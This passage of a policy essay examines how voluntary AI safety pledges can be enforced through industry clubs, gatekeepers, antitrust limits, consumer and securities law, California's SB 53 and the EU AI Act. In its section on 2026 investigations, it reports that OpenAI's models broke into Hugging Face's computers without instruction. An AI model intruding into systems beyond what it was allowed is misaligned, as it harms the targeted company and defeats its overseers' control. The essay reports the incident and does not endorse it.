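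The planned authority would copy FINRA's structure, but without a government behind it, it would lack the source of FINRA's power. American law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so a broker that FINRA expels generally can't keep doing so. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal regulator, also supervises FINRA and can overturn its penalties. But an AI developer could leave the planned authority and keep selling the same model. Steele (2026) draws a similar lesson from finance in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...*. He thinks self-regulatory bodies there can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

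### Who else could shut a developer out?

A club doesn't need legal power if a gatekeeper will act on its decisions, as customers did when the palm oil roundtable suspended IOI. Several kinds of businesses and government offices could act as gatekeepers for AI developers. Some already set conditions for dealing with developers, but none is known to require them to keep their international safety promises.

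The clearest precedent comes from government buyers. The US State Department once required companies to be ICoCA members to bid for its main guarding contract. An agency could similarly require an AI supplier to follow its published safety framework and let a government tester check that it does. A 2025 executive order requires language models bought by the US government to be truthful and ideologically neutral, but those conditions have little to do with catastrophic risk.

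A government can also use its buying power to press a company to abandon a safety commitment. In February 2026 the US Defense Department moved to shut Anthropic out of its supply chain after the company refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The sums at stake are also modest for a large developer. The department's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were worth up to $200 million each. The threat of losing such an agreement might get a company to publish a safety report, but probably wouldn't make it hold back its best model.

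Governments can offer rewards as well. Potoski and Prakash cite a voluntary programme run by the US Environmental Protection Agency, which promised members no special treatment. Inspection rates nevertheless fell by 6.6% for members and rose by 8% for other companies. A regulator could openly offer fewer inspections to AI developers that let evaluators in. However, Nash found that government programmes offering the most relief from regulation tended to have the fewest members. A valuable reward usually comes with demanding conditions, and the companies that most need watching may prefer to forgo the reward.

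Large customers often ask software suppliers for security certificates, and a bank could add a clause about safety frameworks to its next contract. One bank would have little influence over a leading developer. Several acting together would have more, but they would have to agree on what counts as a breach, and many would be giving up a tool they rely on.

Cloud providers and chip suppliers could do the most damage to a developer, since it cannot train a model or serve its users without computing power. Cloud companies ban certain uses in their terms of service. American export controls restrict where Nvidia can sell its most advanced chips, but these rules mostly concern the buyer's country, not how safely the buyer develops AI.

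These suppliers also have strong reasons not to punish a developer. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Nvidia has invested in developers too, and its sales depend on their growth. Google provides cloud services and designs chips, but it also competes with developers, so if it cut off a rival over a broken safety promise, few people would believe that safety was the only reason.

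Insurers have a more direct interest in preventing accidents. Some have begun to exclude harm caused by generative AI from ordinary business policies, and a few specialists sell cover for AI products that have passed an audit. A customer that couldn't insure a product might stop using it, which would put pressure on the developer. But insurance is poorly suited to the worst risks, because no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe, and a rich developer can choose to go without cover.

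A stock exchange has now proposed the most specific conditions. The proposals, announced in *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (Traders Magazine, 1 December 2026), would require annual independent examination of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, along with public reporting. Investors care about a listing, and an exchange can end one, so the threat of delisting might eventually push companies to comply. But the Long-Term Stock Exchange is small, and a developer that disliked its terms could list on Nasdaq or the New York Stock Exchange instead. The proposal would matter much more if those exchanges copied it.

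### Losing sight of the company

Expulsion also ends whatever oversight membership provided, as it did when the Forest Stewardship Council cut its ties with Asia Pulp and Paper. The loss could be worse for AI, because one of the Frontier Model Forum's main jobs is to share information about safety and security. Suppose the other members expel a company for being careless about screening requests for help with biological weapons. If they also stop warning it about new ways to get around its filters, its model becomes more dangerous. The expulsion gives the public a clear signal about the company but may leave the people most at risk worse off.

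Fear of this can make a club reluctant to use its strongest penalty, as may have happened at ICoCA. Members will notice and think punishment is less likely.

### When competitors punish together

Competition law creates another difficulty. Anthropic can usually decide by itself to stop dealing with a company, but if several leading developers agree to shut out a rival, a court may see an illegal boycott, whatever their motives. King and Lenox thought this legal risk partly explained why the chemical association had been so lenient with its members.

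Robert Pitofsky, a former chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, said in a speech published by the agency that self-regulation could give companies a chance to "damage rivals that they fear they cannot defeat in the marketplace", often out of public view. He also said that exaggerated or outdated readings of competition law should not block honest efforts, and that clear, fair procedures could help prevent abuse. An AI club that wanted to expel a member would therefore be safer with published rules, a hearing and judges who don't work for the member's competitors.

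On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. Under American law, similar public statements by executives don't necessarily amount to an agreement, so the subscribers will probably need stronger evidence than speeches. But a formal pact to pause, with penalties for breaking it, would give a future plaintiff the agreement that this case may lack.

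Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the US government for a narrow waiver from competition law so that companies could talk about safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that safety work did not have to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published *AI & Antitrust* in November. Most of the competition experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

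Guidance is probably enough for sharing test methods or warning each other about attacks, which don't obviously restrict competition. It is less likely to reassure companies that want to agree on a pause, because competition law is meant above all to stop competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. An exemption could cover a pause, but it could also protect companies that used safety as a pretext for slowing down a cheaper rival. The best safeguard would be a public body that approved each agreement and could end it. American courts already give some protection from competition law to conduct that the SEC supervises. By going ahead without federal oversight, the developers gave up the chance of similar protection as well as prestige.

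Gatekeepers can avoid much of this problem by deciding separately. Google and Mozilla each published their own reasons for dropping Entrust, based on public evidence. If a public finding showed that an AI developer had broken its commitment, cloud customers or government buyers could likewise each decide for themselves how to respond and publish their reasons.

### Smaller penalties first

A club could also use penalties milder than expulsion. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that communities that successfully managed shared fisheries, forests and water often punished a first offence lightly and repeated offences more severely. The club might first publicly ask an AI developer for an explanation, then publish a finding of breach. It might next require an extra evaluation at the company's expense, and then take away the company's vote and its right to advertise its membership. The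 company would remain a member throughout, so evaluators would keep their access and other members could keep sending it warnings.

Light penalties are also easier to impose. A board that would never expel OpenAI over a late safety report might well publish a finding against it, and a small penalty that companies expect can influence them more than a large one they think is unlikely. A mild first step would also suit AI because many breaches will be matters of judgement, and a mistaken finding is easier to correct than a mistaken expulsion.

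Milder penalties work better when a severe one can follow. King and Lenox compared Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which Joseph Rees had judged highly successful in an earlier study. The institute inspected its members and could take its findings to the federal nuclear regulator, which Rees called a "gorilla in the closet". It did so twice, and in one case the regulator carried out its own inspection and ordered a shutdown.

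The nuclear industry had fewer companies than the chemical industry, and regulation limited competition among them, so an operator lost less by being careful. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete fiercely. In the invented example, the $2 billion lost to a delay would far outweigh any fine or reprimand from a club. If a regulator could keep the model off the market, the company would have less reason to break its promise, because it would lose those sales either way.

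## When can a court or regulator enforce a voluntary pledge?

No regulator backs AI pledges the way one backed the nuclear industry's safety body, but the companies that sign them are still subject to ordinary law. They sell to consumers, raise money from investors and sign contracts, and a false promise can be unlawful in any of those dealings, even if it was voluntary. Since 2025, several governments have also required developers to do part of what they had promised.

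| Legal route | Who can bring a case | What they must prove | What they can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal consumer law | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them; intent isn't needed | Orders to change conduct; fines mainly for breaking an earlier order |
| California consumer law | Public prosecutors; people who lost money or property | An unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practice | Court orders and repayment; fines only for prosecutors |
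| US securities law | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC); investors who bought or sold | A misleading statement that matters to investors, usually made knowingly or recklessly | Fines and damages |
| Contract | The parties, and sometimes people the contract was meant to benefit | A definite promise and a breach | Damages, termination or sometimes an order to perform |
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | Failure to publish or follow a safety framework, or a seriously misleading statement about it | Up to $1 million per violation |
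| EU AI Act | European Commission | A breach of the Act; for fines, one that was intentional or negligent | Fines, corrective measures or withdrawal from the EU market |

### What Nike told its customers about Vietnam

In the mid-1990s, journalists and campaigners reported that workers making Nike shoes in Vietnam, China and Indonesia were underpaid and exposed to dangerous chemicals. Other companies owned the factories, but Nike defended conditions there in press releases, newspaper advertisements and letters to universities that bought its sportswear. It said the workers were safe from abuse and earned, on average, twice the local minimum wage.

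Marc Kasky, a San Francisco activist, sued Nike in 1998 under California's laws against unfair competition and false advertising. At the time, anyone could bring such a case on the public's behalf, and Kasky did so without claiming that Nike had harmed him. He alleged that Nike had made false statements of fact to keep people buying its shoes.

The courts first had to decide whether the US Constitution protected Nike's statements. The Constitution strongly protects speech on public questions, including many honest mistakes, but not false advertising. According to FIRE's *NIKE, INC., et al. v. MARC KASKY*, a trial court dismissed the case in 1999, and an appeal court agreed the next year that Nike was taking part in a public debate.

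In *Kasky v. Nike, Inc.* (2002), the California Supreme Court reversed those rulings by four votes to three. The majority considered who was speaking, to whom and about what, a test that *Commercial Speech and the First Amendment in the 21st Century* (2008) describes as a departure from the established ones. Nike sold shoes, it was addressing people who might buy them, and it was describing its own business. The court added that Nike could readily verify its own factual claims. Because Nike had asked for the case to be thrown out, the judges had to assume that Kasky's allegations were true, and they did not decide whether Nike had lied.

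Nike appealed to the US Supreme Court, objecting in its brief that California was claiming a power over speech on matters of public importance "untethered to regulation of commercial transactions". A campaigner who exaggerated the abuses risked very little, while Nike could be liable for an inaccurate reply that it sincerely believed. This is a serious objection, and it would apply to AI companies too. A developer's letter to legislators about the dangers of AI is much closer to political argument than a safety report that customers read before buying is.

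The US Supreme Court heard the case but dismissed it in June 2003 without deciding it, so California's ruling stood. Nike settled that September, agreeing to pay $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association for factory monitoring and programmes for workers, so no court decided whether its statements were true.

Kasky could not bring the same case today. In 2004, California's voters limited private claims of this kind to people who have lost money or property because of the conduct they are suing over. A customer who paid for a model because of a false safety claim might qualify, but someone who was only worried about the model would not.

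### When is a broken promise a deception?

Nike was describing existing conditions, whereas most AI pledges concern what a company will do in the future. A developer that promises to test every major model may mean it and then change its mind two years later, so breaking the promise doesn't prove that it was a lie.

For more than two decades, the FTC has brought privacy cases against companies whose website privacy policies don't match what they do with people's data. The FTC can treat such a policy as a continuing false statement for as long as it stays on the website. A developer would be in a similar position if it still displayed a commitment to publish safety evaluations after it had stopped publishing them.

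The FTC has enforced a voluntary pledge that crossed borders. From 2000, American companies could receive personal data from Europe if they publicly promised to follow a set of privacy principles. Joining was voluntary, but the FTC could act against a member that broke its promise. In 2011, it alleged that Google had broken its promise when it launched its social network Buzz. Google settled and agreed to outside privacy audits for twenty years. In 2019, Facebook paid $5 billion for breaking a separate privacy order it had accepted in 2012. The fine came only after the second breach because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind.

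Unlike most AI pledges, those privacy principles told companies fairly precisely what to do and came with an advance statement from the American government that the FTC would police them. A promise that AI will benefit humanity is probably too vague for a court to call false. The Seoul promise to stop at an unacceptable risk is more definite, but each company decides what is unacceptable, so a regulator would need internal records showing that the company had exceeded its own limit.

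### The investigations of 2026

Regulators have started asking for such records, mostly because of an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI in August, alleging a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". California served its own subpoena in September as part of a formal investigation of the incident (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

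The FTC's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic began in the summer and became public on 30 September, a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory AI accord at the White House, according to Ruberry's *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (2026). Two weeks later, the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) cited a report that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

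Axios reported later in October that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. A subpoena is a demand for evidence, and the FTC is not known to have accused either company of breaking the law. It has not said publicly which statements, if any, it thinks were misleading, so outsiders can't tell whether the inquiry covers the voluntary pledges.

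Florida went further and sued OpenAI in June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company and Sam Altman of concealing serious risks from Floridians and suppressing internal safety warnings. The complaint cites OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", and PPC Land describes the contrast between such messages and the alleged harms as central to the case. These are allegations, and OpenAI may reply that people don't choose a chatbot because of a mission statement. The more specific claim that OpenAI suppressed safety warnings would be easier to prove or disprove.

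The Florida Attorney General can sue in the public interest, so the state doesn't need to find a customer who relied on a particular statement, which avoids much of the difficulty a private complainant would have. But Florida can act only for Floridians, and a new attorney general could drop the case.

### The suit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026, the non-profits Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) quotes their complaint as saying that no other industry "is allowed to treat its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable.

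The non-profits are suing under the same unfair competition law as Kasky, but while he claimed that Nike's public statements were false, they cite AI executives' warnings about catastrophe as evidence that the danger is real. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint lists five allegedly unlawful practices, including the development of superintelligence and of self-improving AI systems. The suit is therefore mainly an attempt to stop dangerous conduct, whether or not any company had promised to avoid it.

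The non-profits will first have to show that they can sue under the 2004 rule. California's highest court made this easier in 2023, when it held that an organisation could qualify by diverting staff time and money to fight a practice that threatened its mission. They will then have to persuade a judge that the practices are unlawful or unfair, although no California statute expressly bans building superintelligence. A judge might well decide that the legislature should settle a question this large.

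According to Bot Mutiny, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled by 13 November. No ruling has become public since then. Several of the companies sued by plaintiffs who want development to stop are also defending the antitrust suit over their leaders' support for slowing it down.

### Investors and contract partners

The SEC has already used US securities law to challenge a company's safety claims about a site in another country. In January 2019, a dam owned by the mining company Vale collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. Vale's shares also traded in New York, and the SEC accused it of misleading investors about the dam's safety, including in its sustainability reports. Vale agreed in 2023 to pay $55.9 million to settle. The case concerned what Vale had told investors, so most of the people who lost relatives or homes had no claim in it.

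Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public. Investors who buy shares under such a filing can sue over an important false statement in it without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic could therefore face more legal risk for false safety claims in the filing than for the same claims in a blog post. However, a statement that the company believes its risks are low is an opinion, so an investor would have to show that the company didn't believe it, that it contained a false fact, or that it was misleading because the company left out facts. METR's reviews might help an investor show the last of these, since they record disagreements about how Anthropic reached its conclusions.

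Contracts can be more precise, but outsiders usually can't enforce them. California obtained one from OpenAI in 2025 because the company needed the state's agreement to restructure. Most governments won't have that opportunity. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), drawing on a Politico report, describes the California contract as a binding agreement that includes an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. According to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, state officials told OpenAI that they had an "ongoing interest" in its safety work.

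A government buyer whose contract included a safety framework could end the contract after a breach. If an American supplier knowingly made a false claim about its safety tests to get paid, the government could also sue for three times its losses. An employee who knew about the false claim could bring that case on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money. But these rules cover only what the government buys, and the supplier could sell the same model to everyone else without those safety terms.

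### California makes developers follow their own plans

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broader AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a narrower one, SB 53, in September 2025. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, credits a Newsom-convened group of experts, whose approach was to "trust, but verify". Under SB 53, a Californian official has been able since January 2026 to ask a court to penalise a large developer that breaks either of two Seoul promises: to publish a safety framework and to follow it.

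Unlike the Swiss law that makes security firms join a common code, SB 53 leaves each developer to write most of its own rules. A developer must cover certain subjects, such as how it assesses catastrophic risks, but it chooses its own thresholds and safeguards.

The first public accusation came within weeks, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It was OpenAI's first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk level in the company's own framework. The Midas Project alleged that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

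OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the extra safeguards were needed only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed the model could not do (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The company accepted that its framework was "ambiguous" on this point and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy, so it had relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement.

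Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and did not think the wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global tests of independent work, and that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before the release. This criticism is reasonable whatever the framework meant, because an unclear rule gives little protection if the developer can wait to explain it until it becomes inconvenient.

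Nolan reported that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The office is not known to have brought a case, so the allegation remains unproven. Still, unlike in the dispute over Google's late safety report, a court could decide what OpenAI's framework meant and whether the company had followed it. Judges often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but nobody knows yet whether they would treat a safety framework the same way.

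SB 53 also has a large gap. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face. The law focuses mainly on catastrophes, and the hack did far less harm. California is investigating anyway, but must rely on other laws.

New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. All three deal mainly with safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that how California carries out SB 53 will influence AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

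### The EU's code and the law behind it

The European Union has paired a voluntary code of practice with a compulsory law. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, and developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The code, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply with the law.

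*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Kroet (2025) counted about 26 signatories when the first list came out, so some may have withdrawn, merged or changed their names. Meta declined to sign because it thought the code restricted innovation, but it must still obey the EU's AI Act.

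A company may withdraw its signature at any time, just as it could walk away from the Seoul commitments, but signing the code changes how the European Commission supervises it. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the code. Other developers must explain how they comply by other means, for instance by comparing their measures with the code's, and the Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) warns that they may get more requests for information and for access to their models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines. The American government complained that this forced companies to sign. That is an exaggeration, since Meta refused, but signing does bring a benefit that no other AI pledge has offered.

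The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026, including the power to require corrective measures (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of the most powerful models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

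The largest fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's *Article 101*. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, 3% would be $1.5 billion. California would have to prove 1,500 separate violations to impose as much. A $1.5 billion fine would still be less than the $2 billion that a three-month delay cost the imaginary developer in the previous section. An order to withdraw the model from Europe might be a greater threat than the fine.

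The Commission isn't known to have fined a model developer yet, and it may struggle to investigate several developers at once. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, who helped to steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, and urged officials to use their powers more actively (Gao, 2026).

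### How far one state's order can travel

All these cases depend on a connection to the place where the court or regulator sits. Kasky could sue because Nike was speaking to Californian shoppers. If he had won, a judge could have ordered Nike to correct its statements, but could not have sent an inspector to Vietnam or made a factory owner there install better ventilation. Nike could also have complied by saying nothing more about its factories, which would have left working conditions unchanged.

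Some laws help people abroad. The FTC may act against deception in foreign trade if important parts of the deception happened in the United States, and it can seek compensation for foreign victims where the law provides for compensation. If OpenAI made a false promise in San Francisco and a teacher in Nairobi read it, the FTC could have power to act. But the teacher can't make the FTC act, and the agency has no authority to search a data centre in Abu Dhabi.

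The EU calculates fines on worldwide turnover, so the penalty can reflect sales in countries where the AI Act doesn't apply. But if the Commission ordered a model off the European market, the model would remain available in Brazil.

Even the San Francisco suit, which asks for more than any regulator has, could cover only part of what the Seoul clause covers. Four of the five companies have their headquarters in California, so a judge there could impose heavy penalties on them for disobeying an order. Zhipu and Mistral are not defendants, and a California order would not stop them from training new models. Zhipu's shares trade in Hong Kong, where investors might have a claim if it misled them, but that case would again be about what investors were told.

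### Do pledges lead to law or delay it?

Supporters of voluntary commitments often call them a first step towards legislation. SB 53 is the best evidence for this. Legislators could require a safety framework in 2025 because companies had been writing them since 2023, and the largest developers couldn't easily argue that doing so was impossible. The EU's code likewise builds on practices that companies had already tried.

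The laws have mostly adopted the promises that companies found easiest to keep. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a plan, follow it and report certain incidents, but not to stop at a particular level of danger. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, summarized the law to Fortune as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators had given up stronger provisions on safety and liability after the industry lobbied against them.

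It is harder to show that the pledges caused the delay. The White House commitments came 26 months before SB 53, and Congress still hasn't passed a general law on frontier AI, but many American technology laws take longer than that without any pledge. Newsom vetoed the earlier bill four months after the Seoul summit, but his main stated objection was that it covered models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them. He did not say that the companies' promises had made a law unnecessary.

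The federal government's record gives the sceptics more support. Swenson noted that President Trump has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. His administration hosted the self-regulatory accord in September 2026, more than three years after the Biden White House collected its own promises. A government that keeps asking for new promises instead of checking the old ones is probably using them as a substitute for law. But the day after the accord, the public learned that the FTC was investigating two leading developers under a law passed in 1914.

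Accidents may have done more than pledges to bring new laws closer. The Hugging Face break-in exposed the gap in SB 53, and by December 2026 California's attorney general and a state senator were proposing "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). The pledges seem to have given legislators text to copy once they had decided to act, but there is little evidence that the pledges made them act sooner. None of the laws so far has made the promise to stop a legal duty.

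### Promising less

Nike reacted to Kasky's case by withholding its next public report on corporate responsibility. Its critics had hoped to make the company more truthful, but for a while it disclosed less. By 2005 the lawsuit was over and customers and campaigners still wanted the information. That year Nike published a new report and named more than 700 of the factories that made its products.

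AI companies have more ways to reduce their legal exposure, because SB 53 bases much of a developer's duty on the framework the developer writes for itself. A developer may revise that framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. One that replaces "we will pause" with "we will consider pausing" is harder to catch in a breach. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect. It gave other reasons, and OpenAI had loosened its own policy the previous year, so the timing doesn't prove that the law was the cause. But a lawyer advising any of these companies would now have good reason to object to a firm promise.

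In December 2025, Anthropic separated its legal duties from its broader ambitions by publishing a compliance framework for SB 53 and keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that could go further. This lets the company make more ambitious promises without lawyers reducing them to what the law requires. But readers have to check which document a promise is in to know whether anyone can enforce it.

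The EU's approach is less exposed to this problem because the AI Act's duties apply whatever a developer's own framework promises, so a developer cannot escape them by writing a vaguer one. A law could similarly set a minimum standard for when developers must pause, regardless of what they have promised, but legislators would first have to agree on the threshold, which companies have struggled to define.
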